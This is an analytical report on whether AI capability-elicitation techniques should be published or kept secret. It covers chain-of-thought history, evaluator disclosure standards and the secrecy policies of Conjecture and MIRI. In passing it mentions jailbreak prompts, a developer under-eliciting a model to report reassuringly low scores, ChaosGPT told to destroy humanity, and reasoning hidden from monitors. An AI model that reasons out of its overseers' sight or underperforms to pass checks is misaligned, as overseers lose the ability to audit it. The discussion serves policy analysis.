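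The last row comes from a footnote in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, where Christiano allows that the days returned could be negative. The number must average zero across all kinds of progress, because speeding up everything by a day brings powerful AI one day closer. He expects neglected areas to be above the average and heavily funded ones below it. This makes the calculation less favourable to publication over time. Companies were selling capable agents by 2026, so by his reasoning a new agent technique would probably return less time than one from 2023.

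Christiano used the calculation to show that an evaluator's report might do little harm if it accidentally sped up agents. He was ambivalent about the net effect of speeding up agents and did not recommend it as a way to make AI safer. He thought that anyone who wanted to reduce risk had better things to do.

### Habryka's objection about agents

Christiano also argued that agents are a comparatively safe way to build powerful AI. An agent like Auto-GPT breaks a goal into steps that people can read, and it lets developers reach a given level of ability with a weaker underlying model.

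Oliver Habryka disagreed. He expected developers to get better agents by training whole systems on complicated tasks, with success as the reward, and he thought such systems would be among the hardest to audit or align. He saw little evidence that legible steps made models capable, and said he knew of no fair test in which splitting a task among several model calls beat a good prompt. Another commenter suggested Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing code and needs several components to work. Habryka agreed it was a good example, but still doubted that such scaffolding would matter much once a large company trained a model for the same job.

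Later developments partly support both of them. Developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to reason, much as Habryka expected. But those models still write out much of their reasoning, and Starace found in 2026 tests that the scaffold could change a strong model's score considerably.

The objection weakens the case for publishing less than it first appears to. Habryka still thought that sharing information about capabilities was good overall. Christiano replied that favouring better public understanding was enough reason to accept the sharing, and so was welcoming some improvements in agents. Someone who agrees with Habryka about agents therefore still has a reason to publish results, but should be more careful with the agent designs.

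Another commenter thought the main question was whether people would have built the same thing anyway. Testing a copy of ChaosGPT, a version of Auto-GPT that a user had told to destroy humanity, adds little danger if people are about to run it themselves. Building a much better version that nobody else would have tried is harder to justify. The commenter conceded that evaluators often can't tell which of these they are doing.

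### Cotra's survey

Christiano wrote that he would be more sceptical about sharing if he learned that most people in a relevant community opposed it. Ajeya Cotra, a senior programme officer at the funder Open Philanthropy, soon surveyed other researchers on a similar question. She wanted to fund better measurements of what language model agents can do in the real world, but expected the work to bring superhuman AI somewhat closer. She sent the survey to 47 relatively senior people who worked full time on existential risk from AI, with replies due by 8 September 2023, to find out whether going ahead would be a case of the unilateralist's curse.

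Leaving aside other uses of the money, 25 of the 30 people who replied were positive or leaned positive about the funding, one leaned negative, and four had no idea. Their first reactions were more mixed, with 16 liking the plan and 11 feeling torn.

Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 recipients (53%) would still have been in favour. The choice of sample is a more serious problem than non-response, because Cotra picked the recipients herself, though she tried to include academics, company staff, policy specialists and people close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The survey was not anonymous, and her email began by saying that she wanted to launch the programme. Some respondents may have hoped for money from Open Philanthropy or worked with people who did. One commenter thought an independent party should have designed and run the survey.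 Cotra also disclosed that she was married to Christiano, which made ARC Evals ineligible for the funding.

In the published comments, Nate Soares said he had no idea whether the programme would help. He thought evaluations might well give people a false sense of security, and he saw no workable plan for responding to a dangerous result. Habryka leaned positive, but he would have opposed a $5 million project to train advanced models in many game environments. He thought fine-tuning projects under about $1 million were probably good.

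The survey also asked about funding measurements, not about publishing transcripts, prompts or agent code. Its results make it more plausible that a majority would approve of fuller publication, as ARC Evals believes, but a respondent could easily support the funding and still want the agents' designs kept private.

The programme opened in November 2023. Open Philanthropy reported in a 2025 funding call that government institutes had used several of the resulting benchmarks to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. The new call asked applicants to clearly document the model, scaffolding and prompting behind their results, and to keep some representative test questions private. Those questions stay useful only if developers can't train on them, a reason for secrecy that is separate from concerns about speeding up AI.

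### What evaluators release now

METR has become much more open about its own methods. It has released Vivaria, its software for running agents on tests, and posted transcripts of individual runs on a public website. Much of what it now withholds concerns the companies whose models it tests.

METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 is an example. Sato, a METR staff member, listed the redactions in the public version: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato said that none of them affected the conclusions. The checklist still matters to readers because, according to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to it made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. Outsiders therefore cannot check part of the evidence for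 METR's conclusion.

In 2026 METR carried this arrangement further with its first Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read their reasoning and review non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company and needed the companies' approval to publish any of the non-public evidence. It probably saw far more this way than it would have in a fully public process. But a company that can block the release of evidence has different motives from the reviewers of 2023, who worried about helping people build agents. Outsiders may struggle to tell whether a redaction was made for safety or for commercial reasons.

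The UK AI Security Institute also discloses its methods but not its test material. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a test in which nine models attempted each of 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. It names the agent design, which alternates reasoning and action, and the software, Inspect, which anyone can download. The institute keeps the tasks private and calls the two developers "A" and "B". Other evaluators can apply the same analysis to their own transcripts, but they can't rerun the test or match a weakness to a company.

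Some independent testers publish their results themselves rather than through the developer. SecureBio has published reports on biosecurity tests that it ran before a model's launch, including one on GPT-5.5, and plans to publish more when it considers this necessary and helpful.

### Reporting standards and what regulators see

Several groups have tried to settle in advance which details an evaluator should publish. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM, the Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, after consulting 23 experts. The first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks and has 28 criteria, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The score measures how well a developer reports a test, so a badly designed test can still score highly.

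For elicitation, a developer earns half a point by listing how it prompted the model, how it sampled answers, and which tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning it used. A full point requires much more detail, including how the testers designed the prompts, with examples if possible, the temperature, and the limits on time or tokens. Writing only that testers used "custom fine-tuning" is too vague. The developer can leave out sensitive details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body vouches for the work in the published report.

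Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three company reports from spring 2025, on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports predated STREAM and were among the most detailed of their time. At least one report partly satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria in the summary comparison, but none gave full details of elicitation or included an example question. Three people who helped write STREAM did this assessment, though they sent their judgements to the companies for comment before finishing.

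Industry and government guidance differs on how much to disclose. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from an association of AI companies, sorts information from biological safety tests by audience. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canadian government guidance written for an international network of AI institutes, recommends as much transparency as possible by default. The same network's guide to automated tests, NAAIMES (2026), treats elicitation experiments as a regular step in preparing an evaluation. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives developers of the most powerful general-purpose models a voluntary way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

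| Guidance | What the public gets | What a smaller group gets |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Detailed elicitation methods, with example prompts if possible | Sensitive details, which an independent body checks |
| Frontier Model Forum | Analysis methods, task examples and high-level findings | In-depth test methods and high-level model enhancements |
| ISED | Model settings and prompts | Jailbreak methods and hazardous test questions |
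| EU code | A summarised report, as necessary | The full model report, for the EU's AI Office |

An ordinary prompt that makes a model reason better would be public under STREAM and the Canadian guidance, but under the Forum's tiers it might count as an in-depth method and go only to trusted networks. The case for restricting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, is clearer because attackers can use a published jailbreak immediately.

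Independent checking solves only part of the problem. If a government institute reruns the exam-script prompt and confirms the score of 52%, the public learns that the result is genuine, but other evaluators can't use the prompt to test their own models or try to improve on it. They also have to trust that the institute would have recognised a weak prompting effort, which depends on how many good techniques its staff know.

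The EU code sets requirements for elicitation as well as reporting. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use elicitation that is at least state of the art and that matches both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the model's expected use. A summary on LexBlog says they then send the AI Office a model report on the risks and how they assessed them, and publish a shortened version as necessary. A developer can therefore describe its prompts and agents to the regulator and leave them out of the public summary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date the European Commission's enforcement powers would begin.

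Secrecy about techniques could weaken this requirement. A regulator can hold companies to the state of the art only as far as it knows what that is. If a small group has a prompt that doubles a model's score on a dangerous task and keeps it secret, a developer can test without it, report a reassuringly low score and still comply with the code.

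## Checking whether withheld techniques stayed contained

Keeping a prompt secret makes an evaluator's results harder to check, so the secrecy ought to bring some benefit. The hope is that outsiders will start using the technique later than if its finders had published it.

Suppose a group finds a useful prompt in January. If the group published it, it would be in general use by March. The group withholds it instead, a hobbyist posts the same prompt in August, and it is in general use by September. Withholding the prompt has delayed general use by six months. Only one of these dates can be observed, though, so any estimate of the delay has to take the other from a similar case.

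### Why silence proves little

If nobody outside a group seems to be using a technique a year after the group withheld it, that is weak evidence that withholding worked. Suppose the group initially thinks outsiders who saw the technique would have been equally likely to adopt it or ignore it. If the chance of seeing no outside use of the withheld technique for a year is 90% in either case, then seeing none leaves the odds even.

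Outsiders may also be using the technique without telling anyone. If three companies have found it and each has a one in four chance of mentioning it in public, there is a 42% chance that none of them does.

Successful secrets are also missing from the public record. Suppose groups withhold ten techniques and six stay secret. Outsiders hear only about the other four, so secrecy seems to them to always fail. The people who know the six can't correct this impression without giving the techniques away. These people may also overestimate how well secrecy works, since they don't know what their rivals use in private.

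A group could partly solve this problem by writing down each technique on the day it finds it and posting a cryptographic hash of the note, a short code that reveals nothing about the text but can later prove that the text existed. When somebody else publishes the same technique, the group can release its note and measure the time between its own discovery and the publication. Conjecture's access documents could have served as the private notes for such a log. The log would not show how fast people would have adopted the technique if the group had published it. The group could only estimate that from what happened to techniques that were public.

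### How chain-of-thought spread

Chain-of-thought prompting is the best-documented case, and the idea is older than the models that made it useful. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Paul Christiano cites his own 2016 discussion of how models trained on human feedback might solve harder problems by using chain of thought and splitting up tasks. He also reports that people at OpenAI discussed the technique before the company trained GPT-3.

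OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. According to Christiano, several people independently found the technique within two months of its release. Gwern, in *NN Inner Monologue*, dates the discovery to July 2020 and credits early users of OpenAI's API and of the game AI Dungeon. GPT-3 failed at most simple multiplication problems, but these users got correct answers by writing a dialogue in which a fictional character worked through the problem. Gwern adds that nobody predicted this before the model came out, which conflicts with Christiano's account unless the discussion inside OpenAI was not shared outside the company.

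One of those early experiments is still online. Zachary Robertson's *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020) describes how he got GPT-3 to add a list of numbers by splitting the job between two sessions of AI Dungeon. One session removed the first number from the list, and the other added it to a running total. This produced the correct answer of 21 for the list 9, 3, 4, 5, though Robertson had to ask again twice when the model gave no answer. Larger sums went badly. At one point the model tried to carry a digit and got 1,241 for 115 plus 23.

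janus recalls in *Cyborgism* having written about the technique and the reason it works in 2020, two years before most people recognised it. Other heavy users of GPT-3 knew about it too, janus adds, because they were spending hours a day working out how to get useful work from the model. This is a recollection from 2023, but it fits with what other people were posting in 2020.

In February 2021, Reynolds and McDonell put the idea into a paper. They credited Robertson and a Twitter user who had walked GPT-3 through checking answers by brute force, and noted that people mostly shared such methods on blogs and social media. In those demonstrations a person guided the model at every step, which made the method impractical for tests with thousands of questions. Reynolds and McDonell replaced the person with general-purpose openings such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps."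 To tell when the model had finished reasoning, their program calculated after each token the probability the model gave to the words "Thus, the correct answer is" coming next, and inserted them when that probability peaked.

In January 2022, Google researchers published the paper that gave chain-of-thought its name. Their prompts included worked examples with the intermediate steps written out. Google's blog post *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought* (May 2022) reports that the method let models of about 100 billion parameters or more solve problems they could not solve with ordinary prompts. Kojima and colleagues published their one-sentence version that same month. By 2023, according to Gwern, developers routinely trained models on reasoning of this kind. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, which learns to improve its chain of thought through reinforcement learning.

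The idea therefore took about 18 months to get from users' posts to a well-known paper, and a little over four years to get from those posts to o1.

### Why it took so long

Christiano gives two reasons for the slow start: few people had access to GPT-3, and the technique did not yet work very well.

The replies to Robertson's post support both. One reader pasted in the same opening question and got a muddled answer, and also failed to reproduce other people's published examples. Another could not reproduce the results even with a paid account. AI Dungeon's free setting ran the older GPT-2, and the version of GPT-3 behind the paid setting may have been weaker than the one OpenAI offered to developers. Robertson almost gave up several times while looking for prompts that worked. However, access can't have been the only obstacle for large companies, because Google demonstrated the effect on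 its own 137-billion-parameter model.

EleutherAI measured how well writing out the steps worked when GPT-3 evaluated arithmetic expressions with nested brackets. Every prompt contained ten worked examples.

| Levels of nesting | Answer only | With written steps | Outputs with a broken format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 66.4% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 39.5% | 25.8% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 17.2% | 46.3% |

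On the hardest expressions, writing out the steps made GPT-3 ten times as accurate, but it still got five in six wrong. EleutherAI also padded the answer-only prompts with spaces, to allow the model as much computation as the written steps allowed. This lowered the scores slightly, so the gain came from the steps themselves, not the extra length. On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice word problems, the steps made almost no difference. GPT-3 scored 20.8% without them and 22.5% with them, while guessing would score 20%.

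Gwern explains this pattern with the same formula as Conjecture's leak arithmetic, pⁿ, where p is now the chance of getting one step right and n is the number of steps. A model solves a five-step problem 13% of the time if it gets two steps in three right, 59% of the time at 90% per step, and 95% of the time at 99%. Small improvements in a model can therefore make written reasoning useful when it was previously only a curiosity. Models had improved a great deal by 2022, when worked examples with steps raised the score of Google's much larger PaLM model on school mathematics problems from about 18% to 58%.

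Lack of attention is harder to separate from weak results. Gwern says GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed the discovery widely, but also that EleutherAI and then several academic groups "rediscovered" it, one of them under the name "scratchpad". Academic researchers may not have read the forums, or may have found nothing there they could cite. Reynolds and McDonell printed examples of stepwise reasoning but reported test scores only for translation.

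About 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, researchers learned that a model already in public use could do far more than they had thought. Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, suggests from this that tests before release can't reliably show what a model is capable of. The warning is fair, although some users had known about this ability for most of the 19 months.

### Obscurity is not secrecy

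Chain-of-thought prompting appeared on a public forum in 2020 and in a paper by early 2021, but most researchers took no notice of it until 2022. Because nobody hid it, the case shows how long a public idea can stay obscure, and gives only indirect evidence about secrecy.

The case does provide a baseline, though. The idea was public for 18 months before Google published in January 2022. If janus had written nothing, the forum posts had never appeared, and Google had still published then, those 18 months would have looked like successful containment. So a group that withholds a technique and sees no uptake for a year and a half can't conclude from this that withholding worked, because the same thing could have happened if the technique had been published on a small forum.

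If any one of the 2020 users had kept quiet, it would probably have made very little difference. If "several" discoveries in two months means three, they came about three weeks apart, so someone else would soon have posted the idea. If all of them had agreed to keep quiet, the technique might have stayed off the forums for longer. But that would not have kept it from OpenAI, which had the most powerful model and, by Christiano's account, already knew about the technique.

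Such an agreement would have had the most effect on people who learn from forums, including hobbyists and many alignment researchers. Academic researchers might have lost something too, since some of them read Reynolds and McDonell.

### Agent software spread before it worked

Christiano says that people similarly developed and explored tools for turning language models into agents, such as LangChain and Auto-GPT, several times independently. He adds that these tools seem to have become popular before they worked in practice. He doesn't list the separate inventors, so readers can't count them from his account.

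In September 2022 the research organisation Ought released the Interactive Composition Explorer, a Python library for writing and debugging programs that combine many calls to a language model. Ought's *Factored Cognition* lists it alongside a tutorial from the same month. Ought did this work partly because breaking thought into small tasks is central to Christiano's approach to alignment. LangChain appeared a month later, and Auto-GPT in March 2023. LangChain probably didn't grow out of Ought's release, since only a month separated them, but the dates alone can't rule it out.

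Auto-GPT shows why independent discoveries are hard to count. A description of ARC Evals' tests inspired it. If another programmer had read the same description and built a similar agent, the two programs would look like separate inventions, but both might have appeared later without the description. The pair would show that the idea was easy to build on, but not how soon anyone would have thought of it unaided.

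The popularity of these tools also suggests that weak results do not fully explain why chain-of-thought spread slowly. Auto-GPT did not work well either, yet it attracted a large audience within weeks. By then anyone could pay for access to a capable model, and ChatGPT had made millions of people curious about what else such models could do. A technique that works badly can apparently spread fast if enough people can try it. Groups could rely on obscurity much less in 2023 than in 2021.

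Christiano thinks general inventions of this kind usually matter less than the tedious work companies do to adapt a model to one job when they build a product. On that view, keeping an agent's general design secret does little to contain its capabilities, because a product team can reach much the same performance by trial and error on its own task.

### Spillover from published safety work

There is surprisingly little evidence that published safety research has helped capabilities, and Lawrence Chan was right to ask Leake for examples. The clearest example is H3, a model design that Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues described in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* in December 2022.

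A transformer, the standard design for language models, compares each token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation on long texts. H3 belongs to a family called state space models, which carry a running summary forward instead. Earlier state space models needed less computation on long texts but were worse at language. To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues tested them on two small artificial tasks. One came from interpretability research at Anthropic on "induction heads", parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. The older models did poorly, so the team designed H3 to do both tasks. H3 matched a transformer on them and came close to one at predicting ordinary text. A version that kept two of the transformer's attention layers did slightly better than a full transformer.

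The H3 paper credits the interpretability work, and later designs such as Mamba built on H3. It is unknown how much time the team saved by borrowing a task from that work. The other task, which tests whether a model can recall paired items, came from earlier work outside safety research, and the team might have reached the same design with that task alone. Transformers are also still the dominant design, so the total effect on AI progress was probably modest.

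H3 is only a partial guide to how prompting techniques spread. Turning a finding about induction heads into a new model took experts, computing power and a good deal of further invention, and the work was published in a paper with references. Anyone can use a prompt as soon as they read it, and a product team that copies one has no reason to cite its source. Spillover from prompting research should therefore be faster than in the H3 case and much harder to document.

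The one documented link for chain-of-thought is in a 2022 comparison of prompt wordings by Kojima and colleagues, which included "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." They credited this wording to Reynolds and McDonell, who first described Loom in print, and noted that nobody had measured its effect. It scored 72.2% on the MultiArith problems and gave almost 90% of the improvement that their own sentence did. The older wording had been public for 15 months by then, although it might have helped much less with the models available when it first appeared.

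This shows that academic researchers read and used prompting work from Loom's early circle, but not that they depended on it. Kojima and colleagues found several other wordings that worked about as well, and Google's paper had already drawn attention to step-by-step reasoning. Withholding the 2021 sentence would probably have delayed them very little.

### How much prompts and agent designs still add

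Containing a technique matters more when the technique greatly improves a model's capabilities. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues compared techniques by estimating how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement. They covered prompting, tools, agent scaffolds, methods for choosing among answers, and some light extra training. Most of the techniques improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. Davidson and colleagues relied on published scores and ran no experiments of their own, and a technique that helps a lot on one test may do nothing on another.

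Those estimates describe models with little or no training in step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) lets readers compare how such training and better sampling affect scores on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American school students.

| Model and method | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one answer | 9.3% |
| GPT-4o, most common of 64 answers | 13.4% |
| o1, one answer | 74.4% |
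| o1, most common of 64 answers | 83.3% |
| o1, best of 1,000 answers as ranked by a learned scorer | 93% |

Elsewhere in the same post, OpenAI gives GPT-4o's single-answer score as 12%, but the difference is too small to matter here. Moving from GPT-4o to o1 added about 65 points. Voting among 64 answers added about four points for GPT-4o and nine for o1. Training therefore accounted for most of the improvement, and voting added more after training than before it.

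A programming contest gave a similar result. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. The model scored 213 points when software chose which of its many attempts to submit, and would have averaged 156 if they had been chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold, without any clever selection.

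In tests from 2025 and 2026, Karan and Du's sampling procedure, Starace's scaffolds and McFadyen and colleagues' larger token allowances also produced gains of more than ten points without any change to the model. The tests used different models and tasks, so they can't show whether such gains are growing or shrinking.

Training has largely replaced the prompt wording that makes a model reason in steps. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that developers train every reasoning model to produce a chain of thought. The old one-sentence prompts now do little for such models. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell says in the article that the method clearly improves results, though the text doesn't necessarily reflect what happens inside the model. Larger token allowances, agent scaffolds and ways of choosing among answers have kept more of their value,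 perhaps because they give the model resources that training alone can't supply.

A model's written reasoning steps may become less important. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", which lets it do some of its reasoning outside its written steps. Prompts that shape those steps would then influence less of the model's reasoning.

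Absorption into model training shortens the useful life of a secret prompt, but it is also a reason to keep the prompt secret. The largest gains from chain-of-thought came after developers trained models to do it, and a developer can learn from a prompt what is worth training. This argument is weak for chain-of-thought, because OpenAI had the idea before the prompters did, but it would be stronger for a technique that no large developer had thought of.

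### What happened when OpenAI hid o1's reasoning

OpenAI's release of o1 is closer to a real test of withholding. The company announced that it had trained the model's chain of thought with reinforcement learning, but it did not publish the details of the method, and it showed users only a summary of the reasoning. Its stated reasons for hiding the full reasoning included user experience, the wish to monitor the raw reasoning for signs of manipulation, and competitive advantage.

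In January 2025, four months after the announcement, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1, along with a paper on how it had trained the model with reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the same AIME exam, slightly above the single-answer score OpenAI had reported for o1.

What OpenAI withheld in September therefore delayed DeepSeek by at most four months. The actual delay was shorter, because DeepSeek would have needed time to copy even a fully published method. DeepSeek had also published work on reinforcement learning for mathematics in early 2024, so it was already moving in this direction, and everyone learned from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked. OpenAI may have gained more time by staying silent before the announcement than by hiding the transcripts. Measuring that would require knowing when its researchers first got the method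 to work and how soon a rival would have followed if they had announced it then.

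## Counting what secrecy cost alignment researchers

Delaying the spread of a technique by a few months is worthwhile only if the delay helps alignment researchers more than secrecy hinders them. Ryan's headcount calculation depended heavily on how much secrecy slows safety work, which nobody has measured. The evidence is mostly forecasts by two groups that chose secrecy, those groups' later reviews of their own work, and the recollections of a few people who worked under secrecy rules.

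### The costs two groups expected

Conjecture and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) both wrote down the drawbacks they expected from secrecy. Conjecture did so in notes attached to its 2022 policy. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, did so in its *2018 Update* (2018), which announced that most of MIRI's results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them.

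| Cost | Conjecture's notes | MIRI's list |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated work | Sharing prevents duplicate projects | The longer a result stays private, the likelier that others spend time finding it again |
| Missing criticism | Asking many people about your work "helps a lot" | Less feedback from visitors and researchers elsewhere |
| Overhead | Leaders need to see that people are doing useful things | Social costs and extra logistics |
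| Hiring | Avoid employing people who have difficulty keeping secrets | Fewer chances to attract and try out new researchers |
| Funding | Not listed | Donors can't tell whether the work deserves support |
| Strain on staff | An "emotional toll" | Not listed separately |

Soares expected these drawbacks to be substantial. He hoped to partly offset the hiring problem and wasn't very worried about slowing down researchers elsewhere, but he thought MIRI would probably face the other drawbacks in full.

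Duplicated work is the easiest harm of secrecy to calculate, but the hardest to observe. Suppose four groups want the invented exam-script prompt and each needs two weeks to find it. If the first group publishes, the other three save up to six weeks in total. But some duplication happens even without secrecy. Several people found chain-of-thought independently in 2020, when nobody was hiding it. Neither Conjecture nor MIRI described a real case of two secret projects that turned out to be the same, and outsiders would be unlikely to hear of one.

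### What Conjecture blamed for its slow progress

In November 2022 Conjecture reviewed its first eight months and concluded that most of its efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment. Its interpretability team had proposed that the basic units of a neural network might not be single neurons but polytopes, which are regions in the space of the network's internal activity. The company judged that this idea had so far been of negligible practical value. It had also spent months on *Simulators*, an essay by janus whose framing experienced alignment researchers had not found helpful.

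Conjecture blamed some of the delay on excess polish. It kept revising the polytope paper instead of releasing it sooner, partly to avoid embarrassment and partly because it overestimated how much polish would help with fundraising. It spent a few months making its research easier for funders to follow, and fundraising took up senior staff's time. The company therefore decided to publish faster, even if some of what it published was "stupid".

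Conjecture kept its infohazard policy, and none of this was a judgment on it. After the company switched to shorter research cycles, its interpretability team learned more in two months than in the previous six. The written policy was in force during those two months, so the rules left room for a large improvement, at least for this team. However, the retrospective covers only work that Conjecture could discuss in public, so readers can't tell whether secret projects went better or worse, or suffered more from the rules.

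Conjecture also wrote that interpretability researchers had many short experiments and unpublished results that they should share. In a comment on Conjecture's retrospective, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda strongly agreed. He thought he could probably spend one working day on a small question and find something worth a rough blog post, and he wanted many more such posts to read and recommend. He had tried to lower his standard for publishing, but had mostly procrastinated.

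Nanda also mentioned academic careers. Researchers may find it much harder to publish a result once someone else has published it, which gives them a reason not to discuss partial results. None of his explanations involve dangerous information, so ending every infohazard policy would not have cleared interpretability's backlog of unpublished work.

### Judging work that outsiders can't read

Conjecture's staff had visited Ben Pace's offices, and he had advised them to publish their ideas so that he and others could evaluate them. By November 2022 Conjecture had published a good deal. Now that he could read its work, Pace commented that the team was far more competent and focused on alignment than he had expected, at about the 88th percentile of the outcomes he had imagined.

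The anonymous critics who reviewed Conjecture in June 2023 read the same work but considered most of it low quality. They didn't think all of it together would meet the standard of a workshop paper. They said the company often left its assumptions unclear and chose its evidence selectively. They expected more because Conjecture had by then raised about $10 million and employed at least 22 people.

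These complaints concerned published work, so secrecy does not explain them. Secrecy mattered more for cognitive emulation, the newer research plan that Conjecture kept partly secret under its policy. The critics doubted that the plan was feasible but could not assess it properly without the details. Readers had asked for a concrete research path and the assumptions behind the plan but received no answer. The critics suggested that Conjecture publish more technical detail or, if that was dangerous, show it to a small group of trusted researchers.

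Conjecture's leaders called the critique a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. They agreed that their research output had been weak, noted that they had already written this publicly, and offered to debate their strategy with anyone.

One reader argued in Conjecture's defence that the company had been running short projects in search of a rare large success, and had labelled the results as preliminary. Some of these projects took about three people two weeks. Even so, its work on the structure of model weights and on sparse coding, a way of separating the concepts mixed together inside a network, had led several independent researchers to change direction. The critics replied that the failed projects also cost money, and asked how anyone should judge an organisation if not by its output.

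The reader proposed judging the process that produces the output. That is reasonable for a group that takes long shots, but a secrecy policy can hide the process as well. A funder who can see neither has to rely on the leaders' past work, and the critics thought Conjecture's leaders had done little in alignment. Secrecy is therefore likely to hurt a new group more than an established one.

Confidentiality also limited what the critics could tell readers. They relied on unnamed sources for some claims about how Conjecture presented itself to investors, and could not share the details.

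### MIRI's longer trial

MIRI was an established group when it adopted its policy in 2018. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called the decision the most extreme reaction it had yet seen, while AI researchers were considering how to respond to possible misuse of their work.

MIRI was trying to turn vague puzzles about alignment into precise questions, work it called "deconfusion". Soares gave two examples of what a successful result might look like. One was interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound. It shows how large the error could be but doesn't make computers faster, so a similar alignment result would be safe to publish. The other was probability theory, which was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. A result like that might help people build more powerful AI, and Soares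 thought it very hard to predict what a new insight would lead to years later.

Most of Soares's other reasons were about speed. Researchers held back from ideas they had not yet assessed for danger. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Secrecy would also let them spend less time explaining early work that outsiders found confusing. Soares expected a significant net gain in speed. *On MIRI's new research directions*, a reader's response to the decision, calls the argument about focus persuasive.

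The evidence for this gain was MIRI's own impression, with no comparison group. The argument for secrecy is also weaker for prompting techniques, because a safety tester can use a new prompt on the day they read it. MIRI's early theory was of little use to most outsiders, so MIRI gave up little by not sharing it.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the research begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort, partly because it was moving too slowly. Soares did not know whether the cause of the failure was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory, and he did not mention secrecy. The slow pace is disappointing for a secrecy policy meant to speed up the work, but the work might have gone just as slowly in public.

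Secrecy made MIRI's failure less useful to other people. If the theory was wrong, outside readers couldn't point this out while the work was going on. As long as the details stay private, other researchers can't learn which approaches MIRI tried, so they may repeat them.

MIRI's figures don't clearly show the trouble with money and hiring that secrecy was expected to cause. By December 2020, MIRI had received about $6.4 million that year and expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million. Open Philanthropy provided $4.38 million, or 69% of the income. One large funder that trusts a group's leaders can apparently make up for many small donors who can't see the work. At the end of 2017, MIRI planned to hire about ten researchers in two years. It ended that period with eight more than it started with, and a ninth was due to arrive in February 2020. Nobody knows how many good candidates lost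 interest because they couldn't read the research.

Some staff left MIRI in 2020, and MIRI said this was because it was moving away from the work that suited them. When Soares later handed over the leadership, he said morale had been low in recent years. His successor, Malo Bourgon, attributed this to pessimism about AI, lost hope in the main research directions, and leaders who showed their despair openly, and did not list secrecy as a cause either.

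MIRI's policy had no clear end. In 2020 most of the institute's research was still private by default, although it published some theory, including new mathematical frameworks for agency and for reasoning under uncertainty. In a discussion of the change of leadership, someone from MIRI said the institute had explained its research poorly partly because "we were/are keeping our work secret on purpose". In its next strategy update, MIRI (2024) ranked policy and public communication above research. It also planned to expand the research team, partly to explain results better, but did not announce a repeal of the 2018 rule.

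### Inside one closed project

*Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) is the most detailed account of working under MIRI's rules. Kwa worked there from September 2022 to September 2023, part-time for the second half, on a team that grew from three people to six. Soares mentored the team for about one week in every six. The team's goal became understanding the basic nature of goal-directed thinking, and Kwa was disappointed with what they produced.

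Soares kept most of his own detailed ideas from the team because he thought they were close to capabilities insights. Kwa thought that knowing them would have made the project more likely to succeed, though not certain to. The clearest example of secrecy delaying useful criticism is that the team also shared little with other alignment researchers. When Kwa and his colleagues finally talked to one of them, Buck Shlegeris, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner.

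An approval process can stop people from sharing ideas even when nobody refuses permission. The team had difficulty deciding what it could share. Researchers needed Soares's approval to share his ideas but could share their own as they saw fit. But they had joined to learn his way of thinking, so most of their ideas owed something to him. Before sharing anything, they would have needed a long conversation about where each part came from, which strongly discouraged them from sharing at all.

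Soares later said that under his agreement, the team owed its privacy obligations to Vivek Hebbar, one of the researchers, and to Hebbar's own judgement. He accepted that he might not have made this clear to everyone, so some of the caution may have come from a misunderstanding. One defender of MIRI's policy had explained that if everyone on a project thought a result should obviously be public, they could release it without bureaucracy.

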